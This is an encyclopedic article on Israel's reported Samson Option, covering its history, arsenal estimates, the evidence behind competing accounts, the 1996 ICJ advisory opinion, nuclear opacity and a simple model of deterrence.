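# The Samson Option and last-resort nuclear threats by smaller nuclear states

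## Background: nuclear deterrence and the smaller arsenals

The Samson Option is outsiders' name for Israel's reported readiness to use nuclear weapons on a massive scale if the state faces destruction. The name refers to the biblical Samson, who pulled down a temple on his enemies and himself. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so no official text sets out the threat. The Samson Option is still the best-known example of a last-resort threat, meaning a threat to use nuclear weapons only when the state's survival is at stake.

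Much of the theory of nuclear strategy grew out of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each of which could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. A small nuclear state, by contrast, has far fewer weapons and may fear a conventional invasion as much as a nuclear attack. Whether a last-resort threat can protect it depends largely on what its opponents believe.

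### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the opponent that attacking would not be worth it. China's government, for instance, says its arsenal is meant to keep other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

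Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with harm that outweighs its gain. For example, a state too weak to stop an invading army may threaten to destroy the invader's capital. The Samson Option is a threat of this kind. Deterrence by denial aims to convince the attacker that it will not achieve its aim. Israel's missile defences are an example, since an opponent that expects interceptors to stop most of its missiles has less reason to fire them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's country profile *Israel* rates those defences as highly effective against missiles from Iran and from the Houthis of Yemen. Both fired missiles at Israel anyway, so effective defences do not always deter attacks.

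First use means using nuclear weapons before the opponent has used any, as when a general who is losing a conventional battle fires a nuclear weapon at the advancing tanks. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the pledge in November 2025. A first strike is first use meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can fire. For example, a single missile with several independently aimed warheads could destroy missiles in as many as ten silos. The general who fires at the tanks has not made a first strike, because the invader's nuclear weapons, if it has any, are still intact. None of the states that Israel has fought had nuclear weapons at the time, so any Israeli use in those wars would have been first use.

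A second strike is nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times so that it could still launch a second strike if its bases were attacked. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads.

Strategists also distinguish counterforce targeting, which aims at the opponent's weapons, such as a missile in its silo, from countervalue targeting, which aims at its cities and economy, such as a port and the factories around it. A state with 90 warheads could not hope to disarm Russia, which has 324 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles alone, but it could destroy many cities. Small arsenals are therefore suited to countervalue threats when the opponent is a large nuclear power.

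Credibility is how strongly an opponent believes that a state would carry out its threat. European governments worry about it when they ask whether an American president would risk nuclear war to defend them. Partly because of that doubt, Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe.

### How likely retaliation has to be

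A simple calculation shows how credibility and punishment work together. Suppose that an attacker gains G if it attacks and no retaliation follows, and suffers a net loss of C if retaliation does follow. If it stays at home it gains and loses nothing. Let p be the probability that the attacker assigns to retaliation. The expected value of attacking is then

(1 − p) × G − p × C

and the attacker holds back when this is less than zero. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

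p > G / (G + C)

If an attacker gains G = 10 when the target does not retaliate and loses C = 100 when it does, the threshold is a 10/110, or about 9%, chance of retaliation. An attacker that puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 4.5 units (0.95 × 10 minus 0.05 × 100), so it attacks. At 15% it expects to lose 6.5 units, so it does not. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of C to G affects the threshold.

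So a threat can work even when the opponent thinks that the threatening state would probably not carry it out. The more harm the threatened retaliation would do, the more doubt the threat can survive. If the harm to the attacker would only equal its hoped-for gain, the threshold is 50%. If the harm would be a hundred times as great, the threshold falls to about 1%. This is much of the appeal of nuclear weapons to a state that cannot match its enemies in tanks and aircraft. However, the formula treats p and C as independent, when a more extreme threat gives an opponent more reason to doubt that anyone would carry it out.

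The same calculation covers denial. If good defences halve the expected gain from 10 to 5, the threshold drops from about 9% to a little under 5%, so a less believable threat is enough to deter.

This calculation makes the strong assumptions that the attacker weighs conquest and the ruin of its own cities on one scale and cares only about the average result. A more cautious attacker would be deterred by a risk below 9%, while one that enjoys a gamble might be deterred only by a much higher one. If the attacker will not put a value on what it is fighting for, G has no value and the threshold cannot be calculated.

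The p in the formula is also the attacker's belief, which may be badly wrong. A threat deters only to the extent that the attacker believes it, whether or not the state making it intends to retaliate. That belief depends on the information that reaches the attacker's leaders. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Matt Korda warned that leaders of authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis, and may not act rationally under high tension. If he is right, the formula's assumptions of accurate information and rational choice are weakest in crises, when governments most need deterrence to work.

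Perhaps the least noticed assumption is that a government neither gains nor loses by not attacking. A government that expects to lose something by waiting, because it thinks its enemy is about to attack or its own regime will fall, is harder to deter. If waiting costs it S, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it becomes (G + S)/(G + C). With S = 20 and the other numbers as before, that chance rises from about 9% to about 27%. If the government expects waiting to be as bad as retaliation, even certain retaliation of this size is not enough to deter it.

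The formula helps show what a threat has to change in the opponent's mind. It does not predict who will attack whom, because nobody can measure G, C or S for a real government.

### The nine nuclear arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates of their arsenals for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads need some preparation before use. A state's usable stockpile includes both deployed and stored warheads, but not retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

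| State | First test | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none declared | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
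| **Total** | | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** |

Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the world's usable warheads. The other seven nuclear states have 1,645 between them, and Israel has less than 1% of the world total.

These differences matter less for deterrence than they might seem to. In the formula, an arsenal affects deterrence only through the damage it could do (C) and the opponent's estimate of the chance that it would do it (p). A few dozen warheads landing on cities would make C enormous for any attacker. A small arsenal's weakness is a lower p, because an opponent has fewer weapons to find and destroy in a first strike. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also appear to keep all their warheads in storage, so they would need time to get them ready.

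All the figures in the table are estimates, but Israel's is less certain than most. The United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces under a treaty that expired in February 2026, and Britain and France have in the past published totals or ceilings for their stockpiles. Israel has published nothing and has declared no test, so analysts have to estimate its arsenal from the outside. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) bases its figure of about 90 largely on Israel's stock of weapon-grade plutonium and its inventory of aircraft and missiles able to carry nuclear weapons.

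Israel's plutonium alone would allow for a much larger arsenal. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in an appendix to the SIPRI chapter, puts the stock at about 870 kilograms, give or take 100. The panel assumes that Israel's reactor has spent part of its time since 1997 making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in more advanced warheads. Without that assumption, the stock could be as high as 1,150 kilograms. NTI gives a range of 750 to 1,110 kilograms and estimates that this could be enough for 187 to 277 weapons, at roughly four kilograms each.

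The lower figure of 90 warheads comes from counting delivery systems. Kristensen and Korda assign 50 warheads to Jericho ballistic missiles, 30 to F-16I aircraft and 10 to cruise missiles on submarines. These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Israel has about 125 aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and Korda guess that about 50 of them might have a nuclear role. Those 50 include 25 F-15s, which an American official has privately called Israel's "nuclear squadron", but they give no separate warhead figure for the F-15s.

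Other published estimates go as high as 400. The figure of 90 has held steady, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that a new assessment in the Bulletin gave the same figure in November 2026. This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would provide, because Hans Kristensen is an author of the SIPRI estimate and both Bulletin estimates. It seems best to read 90 as a careful guess at how many warheads Israel has assembled, with material for perhaps twice as many or more. The difference matters little to the logic of a last-resort threat, since either number would be enough to devastate any country in the region.

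### How Israel came to have the bomb

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, wanted nuclear weapons because he feared a second Holocaust. He thought a tiny new country among hostile neighbours needed nuclear deterrence for extra security, according to NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*. Esin (2020) dates the programme to 1952, when Israel set up an atomic energy commission under the chemist Ernst David Bergmann. The decisive step was a deal with France. Shimon Peres, then a senior defence official, put it together in 1957 with Ben-Gurion's approval, according to the National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'*, a summary of Avner Cohen's history. With massive French help, Israel built a reactor near the desert town of Dimona and an underground plant to separate plutonium from its spent fuel. The reactor started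 up in the early 1960s. It was planned to produce about 22 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about five weapons at four kilograms each.

Israel hid the purpose of the site from its allies too. When American diplomats noticed the construction from a helicopter in early 1960, their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory, according to *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. American intelligence worked out the truth later that year, but the inspectors Washington then sent never found the underground plant. According to a later Israeli television account, officials walled off its elevator before each visit. Cohen concludes that Israel crossed the weapons threshold on the eve of the Six-Day War with Egypt, Jordan and Syria in June 1967. SIPRI, a little more cautious, writes that declassified American documents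 point to a first assembled weapon in the late 1960s. Israel seems to have developed the capability before settling what it was for. The Arms Control Association's *Crossing the Threshold* describes a leadership that in 1966 and 1967 had still not decided whether to deploy nuclear weapons at all, or whether to trade the programme away in a larger political deal with Egypt or the United States.

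## What the Samson Option is and how well it is documented

The name comes from a story in the Book of Judges. The Philistines captured Samson, an Israelite of enormous strength, put out his eyes and showed him off to a crowd in the temple of their god Dagon in Gaza. Samson asked God for his strength back one last time, cried "Let my soul die with the Philistines", and pushed the temple's pillars apart, bringing the roof down on his captors and himself.

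Writers who apply the Samson story to nuclear weapons usually contrast it with Masada, the desert fortress where more than 900 Jewish rebels killed themselves in AD 73 rather than surrender to an approaching Roman army. Their deaths did the Romans no harm. This difference matters for deterrence because the prospect of the defenders' suicide gives an enemy no reason to stay away unless the enemy would die too, as the Philistines did with Samson.

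### From a slogan to a book title

Avner Cohen's 1998 history of the Israeli nuclear programme traces the phrase "Samson Option" to a circle of leaders in the mid-1960s that included David Ben-Gurion, Levi Eshkol, Shimon Peres and Moshe Dayan. *The Samson Option* (1991), the book by the American journalist Seymour Hersh that made the phrase famous, gives the same origin. Hersh describes secret meetings in late 1964 and early 1965 at a retreat outside Tel Aviv belonging to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, where party leaders and defence experts discussed when to start mass-producing nuclear weapons. Supporters of the Dimona reactor argued that with a nuclear arsenal there would be no more Masadas and the Samson Option would take their place.

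At this stage the phrase was an argument for building the weapons and hardly a plan for using them. Eshkol, then prime minister, chose instead to continue research and put off production. He worried about the cost, and he had received an official analysis estimating that the Arab states were about 25 years away from sophisticated nuclear weapons.

Hersh attributes the phrase to "nuclear advocates" without naming any of them, and he was writing a quarter of a century after the meetings. By then the American writer Norman Podhoretz had already contrasted Samson with Masada in the magazine *Commentary*. Writing in 1976, he predicted that Israelis would fight with nuclear weapons in the end if Arab armies were overrunning them and the United States had abandoned them. Podhoretz told Hersh that this was his own conclusion and that no Israeli had given him information. Some of Hersh's sources may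 therefore have applied a later phrase to an earlier debate. However, War on the Rocks reports that Israeli planners gave the code name Samson to a proposed nuclear demonstration in 1967, which suggests otherwise.

Hersh's reliability matters beyond the question of the name because so much later writing on the subject draws on his work. He did not travel to Israel for the book because journalists there had to submit their work to a military censor. Instead, he interviewed Israelis in the United States and Europe. The New York Times reported in 1991 that much of his information on the state of the programme came from Ari Ben-Menashe, a former Israeli government employee who said he had worked for Israeli intelligence. Scott Berrie of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that most of the findings rested on recent interviews about events more than thirty years old. Other reviewers were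 more favourable, including Gaddis Smith, a Yale professor, who thought Hersh had separated hard fact from a decade of rumour.

Cohen offers the most informed criticism. His *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (2013) calls the familiar story of Israeli nuclear threats during that war a "mythology", with Hersh as its loudest proponent, because no identifiable source openly confirms it. Shalheveth Freier, who ran Israel's atomic energy commission during the war, and Yuval Ne'eman, who was then Dayan's liaison with the Americans on strategic matters, both publicly denied Hersh's version. Their denials are limited as evidence because Freier refused to say which details were wrong, and both men had served a state that keeps everything about its nuclear weapons secret.

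Cohen also disagrees with Hersh about the arsenal. Hersh wrote that Israel had 300 or more weapons, over three times the usual estimate, and that some were tactical (battlefield) weapons. In his chapter *Israel: A Sui Generis Proliferator* (2008), Cohen cites much lower figures and believes that Israel may have done the research for tactical weapons but decided against producing them. Hersh seems reasonably reliable on whether people around the programme talked about Samson, but less reliable on numbers and events.

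### Three threats under one name

Writers use "Samson Option" for at least three different threats, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

One last-resort scenario is first use of nuclear weapons against an invader who is about to win. Podhoretz had this in mind, imagining Israel starting to lose a conventional war with no American supplies on the way. The state still exists when it fires, and it aims to stop the invasion or make the invader's government call it off. Shlomo Brom of INSS, an Israeli institute for security studies, writes that Israel's early planners seem to have regarded the nuclear option as the ultimate insurance policy in case their conventional strategy failed.

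The Samson Option can also mean a second strike after an enemy has devastated Israel. By then there may be little left to save, so the threat succeeds only if it deters the attack. This is closer to the Bible story, although Samson had to be inside the temple he pulled down, whereas a government with submarines at sea can retaliate from a distance.

In its most alarming sense, the name refers to destruction that would reach states that took no part in the attack. The best-known version comes from Martin van Creveld, a military historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The 2003 edition of David Hirst's *The Gun and the Olive Branch* quotes him as saying that most European capitals were targets for Israel's air force and that "we have the capability to take the world down with us". The same remarks are a common source for the line, credited to Dayan, that Israel must be like a mad dog.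 David Perlmutter, a professor at Louisiana State University, asked in the Los Angeles Times in 2002 whether a nuclear winter would not be fitting retribution for centuries of massacres. The American author Ron Rosenbaum suggested in *How the End Begins* that after a second Holocaust Israel might strike Moscow, European capitals and the holy places of Islam.

None of these three men was describing an Israeli plan that he had seen. Van Creveld was speaking of what Israel could do, and news reports give his claim some support. Cohen mentions reports of a Jericho missile with a range of 1,500 miles, enough to reach Rome, which is about 1,400 miles from Tel Aviv. That range is evidence of what Israel could hit, not of a plan to hit it. Perlmutter was writing about justice, and Rosenbaum was imagining what survivors might do.

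Hersh comes closer to inside evidence. He quotes an unnamed former Israeli official with knowledge of the programme, who told him, "Next time we'll take all of you with us", and Ariel Sharon, a former defence minister, who said that Israel could take the Middle East with it. Both remarks express a mood, and neither mentions targets or orders. Hersh also writes that the Soviet Union was always Israel's primary nuclear target, but the reasoning he reports is ordinary deterrence rather than a plan to hit a bystander. Israeli leaders thought no Arab state would dare go to war without Soviet backing, so they wanted to frighten the Soviet Union.

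### The red lines of the 1960s

The most specific evidence on when Israel might use nuclear weapons comes from Cohen. In the mid-to-late 1960s, he reports, Israeli defence intellectuals tried to turn the intuitive idea of a last resort into a doctrine, and came up with four events that could trigger nuclear use:

- a successful Arab military advance into populated areas inside Israel's post-1949 borders
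- the destruction of the Israeli air force
- massive and devastating air attacks on Israeli cities, or possible chemical or biological attacks on them
- the use of nuclear weapons against Israeli territory

The strategists regarded each of these as a threat to Israel's existence that it could counter only with nuclear weapons, and they thought using them would then be politically and morally justified. They also considered all four extremely improbable. The list covers both first use and a second strike, and it involves only countries that had attacked Israel.

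The strategists soon saw problems with using nuclear weapons against a mass invasion, the case that had seemed most natural. Once an Arab army was inside Israel, a nuclear weapon would kill Israeli soldiers and civilians along with the invaders, and it would come too late to help much. If Israel fired while the enemy columns were still on their way to the border, the world would see a nuclear attack on a country that had not yet invaded. NATO planners had the same difficulty in deciding when to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet advance into western Europe. The Israelis also concluded that using the weapons without explicit warning would be politically impossible. According to Cohen, Israeli doctrine therefore requires a demonstration explosion before any real attack, whereas Samson gave the Philistines no warning.

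Cohen thinks the later wars of 1967, 1973 and 1991 made the red lines look even more remote. He concludes that nuclear use is almost inconceivable short of a direct nuclear attack. He describes the core facts of his chapter as tentative, partial and at times speculative. He reports the red lines from his own earlier research, and no text of them is public. It is also unclear whether any Israeli government adopted them, since he credits the list to defence intellectuals, not ministers.

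### Beres and Project Daniel

Louis René Beres, an emeritus professor of international law at Purdue University, has probably written more about the Samson Option than anyone else. His main argument, made in The Jewish Press in 2004, is that most people misunderstand it as a last spasm of vengeance with no role in preventing war. Beres wants the threat to help prevent war. In a 2018 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he wrote that the option's objective must always be to keep Israel alive, and that in this respect Israel should not follow the example of Samson, who died.

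In *Reason And Existence* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), Beres describes a range of threats from limited nuclear reprisal to all-out retaliation, and reserves the name Samson for the latter. He argues that the threat should be against cities and that the weapons should be visibly able to survive a first strike. He also thinks the option could be useful in conventional war, because Israel can bomb an enemy's weapons sites with less fear of the response if that enemy believes massive retaliation would bring its own ruin. But he recognises that a state that sees Israel making conspicuous preparations for a Samson Option may decide to attack before they are complete.

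Beres's definition of the Samson Option is hard to treat as fixed because he has changed his view of which attacks it can deter and what message it sends. In The Jewish Press (2005), he limited it to massive first strikes with nuclear or certain biological weapons. By 2018 he had added very large conventional attacks, and he kept them in *Navigating Chaos* (2024), written during the war in Gaza, where he also ruled out using the threat against Hamas, Hezbollah or the Houthis. In 2005 he described the message to attackers as a warning that Israel would not die alone, but in 2024 he wrote that the aim was to keep Israel alive, not to spare it from dying alone.

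Beres also chaired Project Daniel, a private group of two Americans and four Israelis that gave Prime Minister Ariel Sharon a confidential report in January 2003 and later published it. Its central principle, quoted in *Israel's nuclear doctrine* (Beres, 2014), is that Israel's nuclear weapons exist for "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post". The group recommended conventional strikes to stop enemies from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. According to The Jewish Press (2011), it also advised Israel to keep its bomb "in the basement" for as long as possible, though Beres has since come to favour some disclosure.

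In *A Lecture Delivered To The Dawn R. Schuman Institute* (2004), Beres explained that the group thought Israel's second-strike force should be able to destroy about 15 high-value targets across enemy states in the Middle East, aiming at populations rather than weapons. If the usual estimate of 90 warheads is about right, Israel could still do this after losing most of its arsenal to a first strike.

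Beres mostly gives advice on what the Samson Option should be, but he writes so confidently that readers can forget he is not reporting what Israel has decided.

### Grading the claims

In the table below, "documented" claims are supported by a text anyone can check. "Testified to" claims come from participants, directly or through a historian or journalist. "Inferred" claims are deductions from Israel's forces and conduct, and "speculative" claims have no known supporting evidence from inside Israel.

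| Claim | Grade | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli leaders used the Samson image in the 1960s | Testified to | Cohen's 1998 history, Hersh's unnamed sources and the 1967 code name |
| Israeli strategists listed four red lines in the 1960s | Testified to | Cohen's research |
| Those red lines still apply | Speculative | Cohen reports them only for the 1960s |
| Israel keeps nuclear weapons for threats to its existence | Inferred | A conventional army, a fairly small arsenal and an apparent lack of tactical weapons |
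| Israel would retaliate after a nuclear attack | Inferred | Its investment in submarines that could survive a first strike |
| Project Daniel recommended threatening cities | Documented | The group's own report |
| Israel follows that recommendation | Speculative | Beres finds it plausible but offers no evidence |
| Israel plans to strike uninvolved states | Speculative | Van Creveld, Perlmutter and Rosenbaum |

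Only one claim here is backed by a written text, and it concerns a private group's advice. Cohen points out that Israel itself has never made an explicit nuclear threat. The evidence for claims graded "testified to" also varies widely in quality. Cohen has collected documents and recorded interviews for decades and has opened much of the material to other scholars, but readers cannot check the accounts of Hersh's unnamed participants.

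### Four test cases

An enemy tank breakthrough into the coastal plain, where most Israelis live, would cross a 1960s red line as clearly as any conventional attack could. The fighting of 1973 did not cross it, because it took place on land that Israel had captured in 1967, outside the post-1949 borders. Yet the strategists found a nuclear weapon least useful against such a breakthrough. Israel could hardly bomb its own suburbs, so it would have to threaten targets behind the front, such as the invader's bases or capital. The invasion would fit the definition of the Samson Option, but it is doubtful that Israel would respond with nuclear weapons while it had any other way to fight.

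It is harder to say whether a last-resort threat would cover a chemical attack on a city. Read literally, the 1960s list covers even a possible chemical attack. But according to Cohen's article for the Arms Control Association, planners in 1967 were worried about a massive attack, with many chemical missiles landing on Israeli cities. Beres names nuclear and biological attacks but not chemical ones. One missile that killed several hundred people would be an atrocity, but it would not threaten the state's survival, so a last-resort threat should not apply to it. An attack that killed tens of thousands probably would qualify.

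The damage from a long barrage of conventional missiles builds up gradually, which makes it hard to judge against a red line. The red line on "massive and devastating" air attacks dates from a time when the fear was of bombers, and it sets no numerical threshold. Israel did not respond with nuclear weapons when Iraq fired missiles at its cities in 1991 or when Iran did so in 2025. Such a barrage seems to lie outside the Samson Option unless it brings the state close to collapse, and in a war of attrition nobody could say on which day that happened. However, missiles accurate enough to destroy the air force on the ground would cross a red line even if few civilians died.

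The sources agree on only one case in which Israel might use nuclear weapons, a nuclear strike on Tel Aviv. It is on the 1960s list, Beres includes it, and Cohen makes it the exception to his view that nuclear use is almost inconceivable. The size of the response is uncertain. Israel might destroy one city in return, a limited reprisal on Beres's ladder, or it might launch everything it had left. Beres uses the term "Samson Option" only for the all-out response.

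### What the International Court of Justice said in 1996

International law does not settle whether a state may use nuclear weapons as a last resort. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance, and the court answered on 8 July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which has legal weight but does not bind states.

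The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) reports that the judges unanimously found that no rule of international law specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and that any use would have to comply with humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. They also found, by eleven votes to three, that no comprehensive and universal ban existed.

According to *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, the court advised that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but said it could not reach a definite conclusion about an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the vote of the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it. The seven judges who voted against it had opposite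 reasons. Christopher Weeramantry, for instance, held that nuclear weapons are unlawful in all circumstances, while Stephen Schwebel thought their use could sometimes be lawful and objected that the court had failed to decide the central issue.

The court did not define an extreme circumstance, say who judges whether one exists, or settle whether a state may use nuclear weapons to save an ally. This uncertainty leaves the most room for first use against an invader that is winning, because there is still a state to defend. A second strike on cities is much harder to justify, because humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and destroying enemy cities may no longer protect anyone. Striking states that took no part in the attack would not qualify as self-defence, because that right applies against an attacker.

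The International Court of Justice also addressed threats in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), reasoning that a stated readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the use itself would be unlawful. This reasoning is difficult to apply to Israel, which has stated no such readiness. In *Navigating Chaos*, Beres cites the opinion to support his view that even a pre-emptive nuclear strike could be lawful in an extreme case, but the court declined to say whether nuclear use in such a case would be lawful.

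## How a threat that is never stated can deter

No Israeli government has publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons, yet the Samson Option can deter an attack only if Israel's enemies expect a nuclear response. They have to infer the threat from what they know about Israel and its arsenal. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as nuclear opacity, which many writers call nuclear ambiguity.

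### Opacity, secrecy and bluff

Opacity differs from secrecy because an enemy must suspect that weapons exist to be deterred by them. In 1960 Israel kept the Dimona site secret by calling it a textile factory. The phrase now serves as a hint. In July 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of a "textile factory" meeting with the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, according to the CNN report in Egypt Independent.

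A government bluffs when it pretends to have a capability or an intention that it lacks, for example by parking empty missile launchers where satellites will photograph them. Israel does roughly the opposite with its capability, since it almost certainly has nuclear weapons but does not claim to have them. It could still be bluffing about its intentions, because its leaders might have privately decided never to order nuclear retaliation while letting enemies fear it, and outsiders could not tell.

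A state can admit to having nuclear weapons and stay vague about when it would use them, as Britain and France do. Israel is vague on both points, so it could acknowledge its arsenal without revealing its red lines.

### The 1969 understanding

Since 1965 Israel has promised that it will not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East before another country does. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official who was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, tried to find out what the word meant. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes his exchange with Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington. Warnke thought that a country introduced nuclear weapons by physically having them. Rabin answered that it would also have to test them and declare them publicly. Warnke concluded from that answer that Israel already had the bomb.

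Richard Nixon became president two months later, and his officials spent much of 1969 arguing over what to do. The Pentagon wanted to press Israel hard. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned in a memo that failing to do so would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is...*). Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was more concerned with appearances, writing in July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

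Nixon did not want to use the Phantoms as leverage, so his officials had little to bargain with when they met Rabin on 29 July. They asked for assurances that Israel would not possess nuclear weapons or deploy its Jericho missiles, and asked about its plans to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. Rabin put off answering.

Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, discussed the matter alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. No record of what they agreed has been found in either country, so historians rely on what officials wrote afterwards. Kissinger noted that Nixon's main concern had been that Israel not visibly introduce nuclear weapons or carry out tests. Nixon had in effect accepted Rabin's definition. Cohen and Burr think that Meir probably acknowledged Israel's capability and possibly assured Nixon that Israel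 saw the weapons as a last resort, though they offer this as informed speculation. If they are right, Meir privately told Nixon something close to what Israel has never said in public.

Rabin replied in writing in October that Israel would not "become a nuclear power". When Kissinger asked how that differed from not possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House also ended the yearly American visits to Dimona. It did not tell lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule a visit that June, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

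Under this arrangement, Israel kept its weapons, avoided inspection and pressure to sign the NPT, and received American diplomatic cover at international conferences on the treaty. The United States could go on promoting the treaty without a public quarrel with Israel or its American supporters. Silence also made it less likely that Arab governments would demand nuclear weapons from Moscow. Washington kept to the arrangement even with Congress. In 1975 the State Department would not tell legislators that it was sure Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence agencies were convinced of it.

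Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, denies that there was ever a deal. In *The US silence on Israeli nuclear weapons and the right-wing Israeli government* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), he argues that officials and academics turned a convenient accommodation into a permanent obligation, and that an agreement without any record is not an agreement. He is right that nobody can produce a text from 1969, but later presidents did put something in writing. *The Obama-Netanyahu Meeting* (Cohen and Perkovich, 2009) cites the Israeli journalist Aluf Benn's account of a secret 1998 letter in which Bill Clinton promised sympathy for Israel's "strategic deterrence capabilities" and advance consultation on arms control proposals. George W. Bush and Barack Obama signed updated versions. According to The Forward, Donald Trump's aides found no copies in the White House when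 they arrived in 2017, though the Israelis had theirs.

Accounts of the 1969 terms differ. Entous (2018), in *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel's Worst-Kept Secret*, writes that Israel agreed not to declare or test its weapons. The Forward adds that Israel agreed not to threaten to use them. If The Forward's account is correct, Israel gave up explicit nuclear threats, and the Samson Option has to rely on what Israel's enemies infer.

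### Existential deterrence

The argument that an unstated threat is enough runs as follows:

1. Israel's opponents believe that it has nuclear weapons.
2. They believe that it would use them to survive.
3. They can guess roughly which attacks would put its survival in question.
4. They therefore avoid those attacks, and Israel has no need to declare anything.

This reasoning borrows from McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books, Bundy used the term "existential deterrence" for the deterrent effect that nuclear weapons have simply by existing. Barnett (2001) explains in *What Deters?* that an attacker cannot be sure how many enemy weapons would survive its first strike, how accurate they would be or whether the other side would launch before the strike landed. It therefore has to assume that at least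 one would get through, and the prospect of losing even one city is enough to stop it. The strategist Lawrence Freedman called the argument "immensely seductive" because it implies that a state with safe and well-protected weapons need not worry much about how many it has or where it aims them.

It is not obvious that Bundy's argument applies to Israel. He was writing about deterring a nuclear attack, and about states that openly had nuclear arsenals. The Samson Option may also have to deter a conventional invasion by a country with no nuclear weapons.

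### What opponents know about the arsenal

Israel's opponents almost certainly believe the weapons exist. Much of the evidence appears in a May 2026 letter from thirty House Democrats to Secretary of State Marco Rubio (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs of weapon components. In 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert listed Israel alongside America, France and Russia in a remark about countries with nuclear weapons. The same year Robert Gates, about to become US defence secretary, attributed Iran's nuclear ambitions partly to the nuclear powers around it, including Israel. Gates was an American interpreting Iran, but his explanation only makes sense if Iranian leaders assume the arsenal exists.

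They know much less about whether it would survive an attack. Suppose that an attacker gives each of 90 Israeli warheads only a 2% chance of surviving a first strike and reaching a city. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 84%

That would deter almost anyone who expected Israel to retaliate with whatever it had left. But warheads that share a storage site will probably be destroyed together. If the attacker thinks all 90 are in three sites, each with a 2% chance of escaping, the chance that any survive drops to about 6% (1 − 0.98³), below the 9% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, but they show that existential deterrence can depend heavily on how an attacker thinks the weapons are stored, and opacity leaves the attacker to guess. Louis René Beres warns in JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and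 the Risks of Nuclear War* that silence could lead a nuclear-armed enemy to overestimate how vulnerable Israel's forces are.

### Whether opponents think Israel would use it

Kissinger told Nixon in a July 1969 memo that Israel was more likely than almost any other country to use its nuclear weapons, because its people were among the few whose survival was truly threatened (History News Network, *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*). He was an outsider with good intelligence and no reason to exaggerate Israel's deterrent. Israeli leaders have encouraged the same belief without using the word "nuclear". When a new submarine arrived in 2016, Netanyahu said the fleet's main purpose was to deter enemies who wanted to extinguish Israel.

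Barnett, who taught at the US Naval War College, doubts that nuclear weapons deter merely by existing. Criticising a proposal to store American and Russian warheads hundreds of miles from their launchers, he asked whether a robber would be more afraid of a gun pointed at him or of one upstairs in a drawer. The question also applies to Israel, whose warheads appear to be in storage. But an invasion that threatened to destroy Israel would probably take days rather than the minutes a robbery takes, which might leave enough time to bring the warheads out of storage.

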